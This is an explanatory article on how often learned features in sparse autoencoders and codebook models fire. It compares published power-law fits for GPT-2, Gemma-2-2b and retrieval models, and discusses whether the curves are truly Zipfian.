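# How often learned features fire: power-law frequencies in codebooks and sparse autoencoders

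## Learned features and how their firing is counted

Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. Many now use methods that break those numbers up into thousands or even millions of learned units, of which only a few are active at a time. Over a large body of text, a few units fire almost constantly, most fire rarely and some never fire. When researchers sort the units from most to least frequent, the frequencies fall off roughly as a power law, as word frequencies do in English. A unit that fires once in ten thousand tokens is harder to learn and explain than one that fires on every second token, so the shape of this curve matters to anyone drawing conclusions from the units.

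### Activations, and why researchers split them up

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in many experiments, the main vector at each layer has 768 entries.

Interpreting such a vector one entry at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its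 own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another. With more than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one also picks up those it overlaps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference and explains that a network can tolerate it if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. One sparse feature, Arabic script, made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the experiment by Bricken and colleagues. No single neuron represented it, and the closest one responded to an assortment of non-English languages.

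So researchers look for a description of this kind:

x ≈ m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Here x is the activation vector, m is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of that direction on the current token. N is larger than the number of entries in x, often many times larger. On their own, 768 known numbers cannot determine 30,000 unknown ones, but requiring nearly all the z's to be zero makes the problem solvable.

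### Two ways of learning the units

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while the model itself stays frozen. It turns x into a long vector z of N entries, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z as well as it can. Each entry of z is a latent, and the full set of N latents is the dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines, given here with slightly different letters:

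z = ReLU(W₁(x − m) + t)

x̂ = W₂z + m

The first line, the encoder, uses the matrix W₁ to compute a score for each latent on the current token, shifts each score by a learned amount t, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's column of W₂ by the latent's strength and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂.

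Minimising that distance does not by itself encourage sparsity, so the standard recipe adds a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of all the strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. However, the penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be active, and a researcher has to find by trial which λ yields the desired sparsity. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems with a function called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then just the squared distance. Here k is the number of active latents per token, also called L0. The researcher sets this number in advance in a TopK autoencoder but measures it afterwards, as an average, in a ReLU autoencoder.

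A codebook does a similar job without assigning strengths to its vectors. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted a list of N learned vectors, called codes, into a transformer. For each token, the codebook layer computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector and every code, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction, regardless of length. It adds together the k most similar codes and passes on the sum in place of the original activation. Each code is either in the sum at full length or absent from it.

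Allowing a layer only 8 codes out of 10,000 severely restricts what it can transmit. Tamkin and colleagues calculate that this choice carries 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers carries 4,096 bits even when each number is stored at 4 bits. The network has to adapt to this bottleneck, so they retrained the language model together with its codebooks. Their small model of children's stories then predicted the next token correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the same model retrained without codebooks. When they froze the language model and trained only the codes, accuracy dropped to 47.1%.

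A codebook therefore describes a somewhat different network from the original. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged but reconstructs its activations with substantial error. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model pretrained with a tenth of the compute.

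The firings of an on/off code are simple to count. A graded latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, but weak activations can be unreliable. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script whose firings fell on Arabic text 81% of the time overall. The share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among those above a strength of 5. Some of the firings included in that latent's frequency may therefore have little to do with Arabic. Counting only activations above a higher threshold would give lower frequencies and might rank the latents differently.

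### The underlying feature and the learned one

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something a network represents and for the unit that a method finds. Here, an underlying feature is a property the network represents, whether or not anybody has found it, and a learned feature is a code or a latent. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. However, they read the appearance of similar latents in two separately trained models as a sign that there is something to find.

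Even if underlying features exist, learned ones need not match them one for one. Several latents in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues fired on Arabic script. When the main latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, another did. One learned feature can also cover several underlying ones. Tamkin and colleagues trained a codebook model on sequences from an artificial system with 100 known states, and some codes fired on several states, typically states followed by similar tokens.

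Both kinds of mismatch distort a frequency count. Suppose a network represents some property on 1% of tokens and a dictionary divides it among ten latents that never overlap. Their frequencies then average 0.1%, and possibly none of them matches the true figure. Merging raises the count instead. Nobody can correct for this in a real language model, because nobody has a list of its underlying features, so any claim about how often those features fire is an inference from the learned ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, avoids this problem by building artificial activations from features whose firing probabilities its designers set, by default along a power law. Researchers can then compare the features an autoencoder learns with the ones used to build the data.

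### Counting, ranking and the straight line

The firing frequency of a learned feature, which many papers call its density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. To measure it, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and the dictionary, counts the tokens on which each latent or code fires, and divides by the total number of tokens. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) suggests using about 100 million tokens.

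Firing frequencies from two papers may not be comparable if the papers count over different units. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to image search, counts the images in which a latent fires. A latent that fires on one small patch in every image would have a frequency of 100% by that count, but a much lower one if patches were counted instead.

In any dictionary of N learned features, if k are active on the average token, the firing frequencies add up to k and their mean is k/N. For a given k, a feature that fires very often leaves less of that total for the others.

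Sorting the learned features from most to least frequent and plotting frequency against position gives the rank-frequency curve. Linguists have drawn the same plot for words for about a century. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common word occurs half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation back further, to a publication by Estoup in 1916. The general form is a power law. With f for frequency and r for rank,

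f = C/r^a

where a is the exponent and C a constant that sets the overall level. Zipf's law is the case of a close to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log f = log C − a·log r

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. If both axes of the plot are logarithmic, so that each step along them multiplies by ten, a power law shows up as a straight descending line. With a = 1, every tenfold increase in rank cuts the frequency to a tenth.

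Real curves tend to be flatter than this over the first few ranks. A common remedy is to add a shift b to the rank:

f = C/(r + b)^a

The shift b flattens the curve near the top ranks, but it hardly matters when r is much larger than b, and there the line is straight. The local slope on log-log axes is −a·r/(r + b), so with a = 1 and b = 6.8 the slope is −0.13 at rank 1 and −0.91 at rank 68.

Quantities that follow power laws have no typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrates this by comparing human heights with the populations of American towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest city in the United States has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

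### Two meanings of "tail"

Tamkin and colleagues plotted how often each code fires in their children's-story model and observed that most codes fire very rarely while "a long tail of codes activate very frequently". In bookselling and web traffic, "long tail" refers instead to the many rare items.

Both uses of "tail" are correct, but for different plots. In a ranked plot, the horizontal axis is rank, so the frequent features are at the left and the tail on the right consists of thousands of rare ones. A histogram has frequency on its horizontal axis and the number of features on its vertical axis. Most features are then near zero, and the right tail contains the few that fire very often. Newman's histogram of city populations has the same shape, with a long right tail of a few very large cities. Tamkin and colleagues' wording fits the histogram, although it appears beneath a ranked plot.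 *Visual Words Meet BM25* follows the opposite convention and calls latents that fire in fewer than 10% of images the "tail". The terms "frequent end" and "rare end" mean the same thing for either plot.

The two plots also have different exponents, and it is easy to mistake the difference for a disagreement between papers. Adamic, in *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto*, gives a short argument that connects them. To state that the r-th most frequent latent has frequency f is the same as to state that r latents have a frequency of f or more. So it is enough to solve the power law for r:

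r = (C/f)^(1/a)

The number of latents that fire more often than f therefore scales as f^(−1/a). The histogram counts the latents at each frequency, so it follows the derivative of that number and has an exponent of 1 + 1/a, which is 2 when a = 1. Adamic checked this on the websites that AOL users visited on one day in December 1997. The ranked plot had a slope of about −1, and the histogram had an exponent of 2.07. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) uses the same conversion and gives a histogram exponent of about 2 for words.

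A steeper ranked curve goes with a shallower histogram, so a = 2 gives a histogram exponent of only 1.5. Histograms of firing frequency often have bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale. These bins get wider in proportion to f, so the raw count per bin falls as f^(−1/a) instead of f^(−1−1/a).

### A worked example

The following example is calculated from assumed values, not measured. It assumes a sparse autoencoder with N = 32,768 latents, a size that Gao and colleagues used in some of their comparisons, and k = 32 active latents per token. The frequencies follow the shifted power law with a = 1 and b = 6.8, values close to a fit that Ayonrinde published. The example also assumes that there are no "dead" latents, which never fire over some stated number of tokens. The frequencies must add up to 32, so C is about 3.81.

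| Rank | Firing frequency | Expected firings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 488,000 |
| 10 | 23% | 227,000 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 35,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 3,780 |
| 10,000 | 0.038% | 380 |
| 16,384 (median) | 0.023% | 232 |
| 32,768 (last) | 0.012% | 116 |

The most frequent latent fires about 4,200 times as often as the least frequent. The mean frequency is 32/32,768, or 0.098%, which is roughly four times the median. Only 12% of the latents fire more often than the mean.

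The 1,000 most frequent latents, 3% of the dictionary, account for 59% of all firings, while the least frequent half (16,384 latents) accounts for 8%. Of the 32 latents active on a typical token, about 19 come from the top 1,000 and between two and three from the bottom half.

A histogram of the same dictionary shows 31 latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, 342 between 1% and 10%, and 3,425 between 0.1% and 1%. The count grows about tenfold with each tenfold drop in frequency, as the conversion predicts for a = 1. The remaining 28,970 latents fire on less than 0.1% of tokens. This count falls short of another tenfold increase because the dictionary has no latents below 0.012%.

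The curve needs the shift b because with b = 0 and everything else unchanged, the top latent would have to fire on 292% of tokens and the second on 146%. The 100% limit also constrains k. Doubling k to 64 doubles every frequency in the table and puts the top latent at 98%, so a much larger k would require a curve that is flatter at the frequent end.

The frequencies of rare latents are hard to estimate from small samples. The last latent fires about 116 times in a million tokens, which is enough for a rough estimate of its frequency. In a sample of 10,000 tokens it would fire 1.2 times on average, and if its firings were independent, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none. Real firings tend to cluster, which raises that chance. For example, a latent that responds to Arabic may fire many times in an Arabic document but not at all in most other documents.

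## What has been measured in trained dictionaries

The worked example used assumed values, but researchers have also measured the curve in trained models. They did so first in a codebook model in 2023, then in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma-2-2b, and in 2026 in models that search documents and images. Where they fitted a slope to counts over text tokens, the slope was 1 or slightly above. The fit was worse at both ends of the curve, and counts over documents or images are hard to compare with counts over tokens.

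### Codes in a model of children's stories

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a one-layer transformer with 21 million parameters and retrained it for 100,000 steps on TinyStories, a set of children's stories generated by a language model. Their codebooks have 10,000 codes by default. They plotted a rank-frequency curve from part of the training text, and the very unequal use of the codes reminded them of the Zipfian distribution of words. They did not fit a curve or report an exponent, so the comparison with Zipf's law is based on how the plot looks.

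The paper is also inconsistent about which model the plot shows. According to the caption, the model has codebooks only on its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. According to the appendix, it has k = 1 and codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP layer, which processes each token separately. The model with attention-only codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues analyse elsewhere has k = 8.

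The difference affects the frequencies read off the plot. In a codebook of 10,000 codes, the mean firing frequency is 0.08% with k = 8 and 0.01% with k = 1, so the whole curve is eight times higher with k = 8. The shape could also differ, because every attention head has its own codebook and a ranking that pools several codebooks mixes their curves. Tamkin and colleagues released their code and models, so a recount could settle the question and provide an exponent.

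### The fit to GPT-2

Ayonrinde fitted a shifted power law, f = C/(r + b)^a, to the firing frequencies of features in the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues had released for GPT-2 small. Here f is a feature's firing frequency and r is its rank by frequency. The curve accounted for 98.2% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.982), and for 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. For activations of GPT-2's size, Ayonrinde found a to be about 1.0 and b about 6.8.

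Ayonrinde gives a = 1 and b = 2.7 for written English. Latent and word frequencies therefore have the same slope over most of the ranking, but latent frequencies fall more slowly at the top. With b = 6.8, the most frequent latent fires 2.2 times as often as the tenth. The ratio is 3.4 for English words and would be 10 without the shift (b = 0). By rank 1,000, the shift changes the predicted frequency by less than 1%.

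The rarest latents, those beyond about rank 20,000, fire less often than the fitted curve predicts, and Ayonrinde calls the worst affected "dying". In the appendix, the drop starts at about rank 24,000. The plot's caption omits the dictionary size and the number of tokens, though a drop at that rank implies at least 24,000 latents. The missing token count matters because too small a sample also makes rare latents look rarer than they are.

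Ayonrinde made the same plot for a dictionary before training. Its frequencies already followed a Zipf curve for about the first 3,000 ranks and then fell away, so some of the inequality was present before training. After training, the fit extended to rank 24,000.

#### Imposing the curve

Ayonrinde also used the fitted curve as a design constraint. TopK selects latents for each token, while Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder selects tokens for each latent, so that each latent fires on a fixed number of tokens where it scores highest. The designer sets this number, which can be the same for every latent or fall with rank along the Zipf curve.

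The Zipf version scored more than 10% higher on "loss recovered", which measures how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activations. Forcing all latents to fire equally often therefore makes the dictionary worse, which is evidence that the inequality is more than an accident of TopK training. However, the experiment only compared a Zipf curve with a flat one, and some other unequal distribution might have done just as well. The firing frequencies of Feature Choice dictionaries don't count as further measurements, because Ayonrinde set them in advance.

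### Three dictionaries on Gemma-2-2b

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders of three sizes on a more recent model, Gemma-2-2b. They used second-layer activations from 50 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. The dictionaries had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with k set to 64, 128 and 256 respectively. The ratio of k to dictionary size was the same in all three, so the average latent in each fired on 0.39% of tokens.

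Peter and Søgaard counted firings on 100,000 tokens held out of training, took logarithms, and fitted a straight line with no shift. The exponents for firing frequency ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, and R² from 0.868 to 0.887. They describe the middle of each curve as approximately a power law, but frequencies dropped sharply at the rare end, well below the fitted line.

These R² values are lower than Ayonrinde's, probably in part because the fitted power law has no shift. As in the worked example, an unshifted power law with a = 1 cannot describe the most frequent latents, because the first 6 latents of the smallest dictionary and the first 21 of the largest would have to fire on more than 100% of tokens. The real curves have to be flatter there, and more so as k grows.

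Rare latents influence a fit of this kind more than common ones do. On a logarithmic rank axis, 90% of the latents in a dictionary of 65,536 fall within the last tenfold increase in rank, so a regression that weights every latent equally mostly fits the rarer ones. If their frequencies drop off sharply, the fitted line becomes steeper, and the slope in the middle could be shallower than the published exponent.

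#### Is the drop a sampling effect?

A rough calculation suggests that the small sample alone does not explain the sharp drop, even though 100,000 tokens is a thousand times fewer than the 100 million that Ayonrinde recommends. If a line with slope 1 continued to the last latent of the largest dictionary, that latent would fire about 33 times in 100,000 tokens. With a slope of 1.2 in the smallest dictionary, the last latent would fire about 12 times. If firings were independent, latents with those rates would very rarely have a count of zero.

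Firings are not independent, though. Tamkin and colleagues searched for topic codes by selecting those that fired on more than half the tokens of a single passage, and found codes for dragons, fire and football, among others. Peter and Søgaard drew activations from the first 512 positions of each text, so 100,000 tokens correspond to only about 200 full-length passages. A latent for a topic that comes up once in a thousand passages would most likely never fire in such a sample, even if it fires constantly when the topic comes up. The measured drop probably reflects both underused latents and latents whose topic never appeared in the sample. Counting over more text would separate the two.

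#### Dictionary size and slope

Peter and Søgaard's largest dictionary had a slightly shallower slope than their smaller ones. Ayonrinde kept a at 1 for simplicity and found that similar values of b worked for dictionaries of different sizes. Both results can hold if the effect of size is small. It is also hard to attribute Peter and Søgaard's change in slope to size, because k rose in step with N, and a larger k flattens the frequent end even when N is fixed. Separating the two effects would require varying N with k fixed and then varying k with N fixed.

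#### Strength as well as frequency

Weak activations are often unreliable, as the Arabic-script latent showed, so counting every activation above zero might give a misleading curve. Peter and Søgaard also ranked latents by mean squared activation, which gives weak activations very little weight. A few latents still dominated, and the exponents were similar, between 1.03 and 1.27. The fit was poorer, with R² between 0.741 and 0.857, and the curve again fell away at the rare end.

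Peter and Søgaard sorted the latents of a dictionary, kept only the top ones, and checked how well those reconstructed the activations. Sorting by squared activation worked best at every size they tried, beating other orderings such as firing frequency. A latent that fires rarely but strongly can matter more to the reconstruction than one that fires often but weakly.

Their paper also reports exponents from 0.54 to 0.72 for the eigenvalues of the decoder's covariance matrix. These describe how evenly the latents' directions spread over activation space. They are not estimates of a, because they don't involve firing counts.

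Peter and Søgaard also found that a different training objective changes the distribution. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder to reconstruct the activation from the first 16,384 latents alone, from the first 32,768, and from all 65,536. Mean squared activation in this dictionary showed a separate plateau for each of the three sizes. When they instead drew the size at random at every training step, most of the activation went to the earliest latents. Their plot orders latents by position in the dictionary, so it is not directly comparable with a ranked curve, but it suggests that the distribution partly reflects what the autoencoder is trained to optimise.

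### The same dictionary as a histogram

Many researchers publish firing frequencies as a histogram with a logarithmic frequency axis instead of a ranked curve. Subtracting ranks on the curve gives the histogram's counts. In the worked example, the ranked curve falls to 10% at rank 31 and to 1% at rank 373, so the histogram bar for frequencies between 1% and 10% contains 373 − 31 = 342 latents.

The two plots hold the same information but make different parts of it easy to see. Suppose the 8,000 rarest of the 32,768 latents in that example fired at only a tenth of the predicted rate. In a ranked log-log plot, they would take up the last 2.7% of the horizontal axis. A reader would see a long straight line with a short, steep drop at the right edge, much like the pattern described by Ayonrinde and by Peter and Søgaard.

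In a histogram, the same 8,000 latents, a quarter of the dictionary, would form a separate hump that is easy to see. Their frequencies would lie between about 0.0012% and 0.0015%, while the next rarest latent would fire on 0.015% of tokens, at least ten times as often. But on an ordinary vertical axis, the bar for the 31 most frequent latents would be too short to see beside bars for many thousands of latents.

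The ranked curve is better for judging the slope in the middle, and the histogram is better for counting the latents that depart from that slope at the rare end. Neither plot can show latents that never fired, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers have to report their number separately. Small samples also affect the shape of both plots. With 100,000 tokens, every latent that fired once has a frequency of 0.001% and every latent that fired twice has 0.002%, so at the rare end the ranked curve becomes a staircase and the histogram a row of isolated spikes.

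### Counting documents and images

In 2026, search engine researchers became interested in the same curve because BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, gives more weight to terms that few documents contain. BM25 scores a document by adding up the weights of the query terms it contains. In one common version, a term that occurs in half of all documents gets a weight of zero, one in 1% of them gets 4.6, and one in 0.01% gets 9.2. The weighting would make no difference if every term were equally common.

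Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, applied this formula to latents instead of words. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on the token activations of three text-retrieval models: Contriever, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and GTE-ModernColBERT. They used text from educational web pages and repeated each training run with five random seeds. They describe the latents' frequencies across a document collection as approximately Zipfian.

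For both models that represent a document as a single vector, searching with BM25 over these latents worked better than the usual similarity score. This suggests that the differences in frequency carry useful information, since BM25 relies on them. It does not determine the slope, because BM25 would also give rare latents more weight under many other unequal distributions.

Frequencies per document also differ systematically from frequencies per token. Suppose a latent fires on a share f of tokens, independently each time. The chance that it fires at least once in a document of L tokens is

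1 − (1 − f)^L

For L = 729, a latent with f = 0.01% appears in 7% of documents, one with f = 0.1% in 52%, and one with f = 0.5% in 97%. A fifty-fold difference in token frequency becomes a fourteen-fold difference in document frequency. Above f = 0.5%, document frequencies are nearly equal. Real firings cluster, which weakens this effect without removing it.

#### Images

In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, the image model SigLIP2 divides each image into 729 patches. The autoencoder has 18,432 latents, of which 16 are active on each patch. The researchers trained it on ImageNet-1K, a broad collection of photographs, then applied it without further training to seven specialised collections: birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food.

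They describe a highly imbalanced, Zipfian-like distribution in the share of images where each latent appears. They say the most common latents mostly reflect generic content such as backgrounds and textures, while rare ones capture distinctive detail. The slope may depend on the image collection. A collection of only aircraft images probably uses only a small part of a dictionary built for general photographs, which would make its curve steeper.

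The counting method could also steepen the curve. About 3,133 latents, or 17% of the dictionary, fire somewhere in an average image, but the search index keeps only the 16 with the highest total activation. The paper calculates a latent's document frequency from the images where it is among those 16, so a latent that fires weakly in many images can have a frequency of zero. The bird collection has 5,994 reference images, which gives 95,904 index entries for 18,432 latents, an average of about five each. Counts this low leave the rare end of the curve poorly determined.

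If all latents were equally frequent and fired independently, an average image would activate 47% of the dictionary, not 17%. Unequal frequencies would lower the percentage, and so would the tendency of neighbouring patches to look alike. The 17% figure alone is not enough to separate these two causes, but it is consistent with a minority of latents accounting for most of the firing.

### From measurement to assumption

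*SynthSAEBench* cites Ayonrinde, along with work on word frequencies, as a reason for making its default firing probabilities Zipfian. Users can instead choose probabilities that decline linearly, vary at random within a range, or stay constant, which helps them check whether a method's success on the default data depends on the assumed curve. Because the benchmark assumes a power law, finding one in its default data is not new evidence that real networks have one.

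*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that the frequencies of underlying features fall as r^−a, with a greater than 1, and models how an autoencoder should divide its latents among those features. The model has two regimes, depending on whether a − 1 is larger or smaller than an exponent β that describes how quickly the error on one feature falls as the autoencoder devotes more latents to it.

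Peter and Søgaard's fits would put a − 1 between 0 and 0.2. If β is in that range, a change of 0.1 in the fitted slope could move the prediction from one regime to the other, and the fits are not precise enough to rule that out. The premise also concerns underlying features, while Ayonrinde, like Peter and Søgaard, counted the firings of latents, which may split or merge those features.

### Agreement and disagreement

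Both fits over text tokens show a slope near 1 in the middle of the ranking and a shortfall at the rare end. They come from different language models, autoencoders and research groups, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. However, both models are small, and GPT-2 small dates from 2019, so applying the slope to today's largest models would be an extrapolation. The Zipfian descriptions of latents in document and image search are not directly comparable because they concern counts of documents or images instead of tokens. A straight line that looks right is not enough to establish that either of the two fits reflects a true power law.

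| Source | Learned features | Counted over | Exponent and R² | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Codes in a one-layer TinyStories model, 10,000 per codebook by default | Part of the training text | No fit | A few codes fire extremely often, many hardly at all |
| Ayonrinde | Latents for GPT-2 small, at least 24,000 | Tokens, number not given with the plot | a about 1.0, b about 6.8; R² 0.982 overall, 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000 | Flat start, straight middle, shortfall beyond rank 20,000 |
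| Peter and Søgaard | 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2b | 100,000 held-out tokens | a from 1.00 to 1.20, no shift; R² 0.868 to 0.887 | Roughly straight middle, sharp drop at the rare end |
| Clavié and colleagues | 32,768 latents for each of three text retrievers | Documents | Described as approximately Zipfian | Unequal enough for BM25 to work well |
| *Visual Words Meet BM25* | 18,432 latents for SigLIP2 | Images | Described as Zipfian-like | Highly unequal |

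## Whether the curve is really a power law

The usual argument for a power law depends on two unsafe inferences. The first is that ranked frequencies follow a power law because they form a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, but several other distributions also look straight over part of their range. The second is that the same law covers features that no dictionary has found yet, but a law that fits the measured latents can still fail beyond them.

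### What a high R² is worth

Any set of unequal numbers forms a falling curve when sorted from largest to smallest, so a straight line through the logged values will account for a fair share of the variation whatever the distribution. The table below gives that share for four idealised large dictionaries, with every latent weighted equally. In a lognormal distribution, the natural logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

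| How frequencies vary across latents | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exponential case is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on the slope. If a dictionary's 16,384 latents have exponentially distributed firing frequencies, the most frequent latent fires only about ten times as often as the average, yet the regression gives a slope of exactly 1.

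For a lognormal, R² is 0.82 whatever the value of σ. Peter and Søgaard obtained 0.868 to 0.887, somewhat higher than a lognormal would give and much lower than a power law would. They presumably had to drop latents that never fired, which would raise the lognormal's R² too, so their fits don't rule out a lognormal.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman make this objection in general form in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). Data from a power law fall on a roughly straight line on log-log axes, but data from other distributions can too. A low R² is a reason to reject a power law, but a high R² is weak evidence for one, because R² is rarely low whatever the true distribution.

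The estimated slope is more reliable, provided the data follow a power law. When Clauset and colleagues generated artificial data with a histogram exponent of 2.5, regression on the ranked plot gave 2.57 for whole numbers and 2.49 for continuous values. Regression on a histogram with logarithmic bins gave 1.5 and 1.19, respectively. However, the usual error bars on a ranked fit are far too narrow, because neighbouring points are not independent.

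### A lognormal with the same middle

The worked example of 32,768 latents with k = 32 shows how close the two distributions can be. The lognormal column below uses σ = 2 and the same mean frequency.

| Rank | Power law, a = 1, b = 6.8 | Lognormal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% |
| 10 | 23% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.038% | 0.037% |
| 16,384 (median) | 0.023% | 0.013% |
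| 32,768 (last) | 0.012% | 0.000003% |

Down to rank 10,000, the columns stay within a factor of two of each other. A straight line fitted to the lognormal between ranks 100 and 10,000 has a slope of 1.08 and an R² of 0.98. Beyond rank 10,000 the lognormal drops steeply, and both published fits also found a steep drop at the rare end. Ayonrinde attributes that drop to underused latents that have fallen off a Zipf curve, but it could equally be the ordinary shape of a curve that was never Zipfian.

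Ayonrinde's R² of 0.996 for the middle ranks is higher than this particular lognormal reaches, which counts against the lognormal. But Ayonrinde's fit adjusted a shift as well as a slope, and neither Ayonrinde nor Peter and Søgaard describe fitting a rival distribution to the same counts.

### Testing against alternatives

Clauset and colleagues replace the regression with a procedure that can reject a power law. It first estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. The fit covers only values above a lower limit, because few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. The procedure sets that limit where the data and the fitted law agree best.

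Next, the researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted law, refits each one, and measures how far each is from its own fit. If no more than a tenth of them are further from their fits than the real data are from theirs, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with alternatives by subtracting the data's log-likelihood under the alternative from that under the power law. A clearly positive difference favours the power law, and a clearly negative one favours the alternative. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which applies the same comparison to networks, treats a difference of zero as inconclusive.

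Of 24 datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws, 17 passed the first test. The likelihood comparison then ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24. For almost a dozen, a power law with an exponential cut-off, which falls faster at the largest values, fit clearly better than a pure one. The seven that failed the first test included the number of visits websites received from AOL customers in a single day, the kind of data Adamic had used to illustrate the link between the two exponents.

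Word frequency was the only case in which Clauset and colleagues found a power law truly convincing, and their evidence came from one book. *Moby Dick* has 18,855 distinct words, but they fitted the law only to the 2,958 or so that occur at least seven times. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books without discarding the rare words. One version passed for just over 40% of the books, at a significance level where a true law should pass about 95% of the time.

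These tests would need some adaptation for a dictionary. The lower limit removes rare latents, but firing frequencies also can't exceed 100%, so the fit would need an upper limit too. The latents aren't independent observations, since only k can be active at once. And with tens of thousands of latents, the tests would reject the power law over even a small departure from it. Comparing the power law with a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff would be more informative than testing whether it holds exactly.

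### Ranks and frequencies from the same count

Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, objects to plotting frequency against rank when both are estimated from the same sample. A word that happens to occur unusually often in the sample gets both a higher frequency and a better rank, so the errors on the two axes are correlated and make the curve look smoother than it is. Even if all words were equally common, some would occur more often by chance, and the ranked plot would slope downwards.

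Piantadosi's remedy is to estimate rank from one half of the data and frequency from the other. For a word seen 100 times, a random split might assign 62 occurrences to the frequency estimate and 38 to the rank estimate. On the American National Corpus, the shifted power law still fit very well, but its errors had clear structure. It fit the rare words poorly, and the common words, even the top 25, fell above and below the line in a pattern too regular to be chance. Piantadosi concludes that no simple formula is strictly correct for words, so there is little to gain from comparing formulas to find a winner. He cites Baayen's comparison, in which the lognormal fit *The Hound of the Baskervilles* best and a different distribution fit *Alice in Wonderland* best.

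Neither autoencoder study describes such a split. Ayonrinde counts firings once and takes both numbers from that count, and Peter and Søgaard mention only one sample of 100,000 tokens.

How much this matters depends on how many times a latent fires. Suppose all 16,384 latents of Peter and Søgaard's smallest dictionary, with k = 64, were equally frequent. Each would fire about 391 times in 100,000 tokens, and if firings were independent, the most frequent would fire roughly 470 times and the least frequent 310. That ratio is 1.5, whereas on a Zipf curve it would be in the thousands. So shared errors can't have produced the inequality, but they could easily hide bends in the curve among latents with only a handful of firings.

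For latents, the data should also be split by document. Splitting firings at random would put half of a burst from one article about Arabic in each sample, so the errors in the two samples would still be correlated.

### Why the frequent end has to flatten

At the frequent end, simple arithmetic rules out a pure power law with a = 1 in most autoencoders. If f = C/r and the frequencies add up to k, then

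C = k / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ k / (ln N + 0.577)

The top latent has frequency C, and no frequency can exceed 1. So a pure law requires

k ≤ ln N + 0.577

For N = 16,384, the limit on k is 10.3. With k = 64, the top latent would have to fire 6.2 times per token, but it can fire at most once. A bigger dictionary raises the limit only slightly, because the limit grows with the logarithm of N and is still only 17 at 16 million latents. A steeper curve lowers the limit, to 4.9 for a = 1.2 and 16,384 latents.

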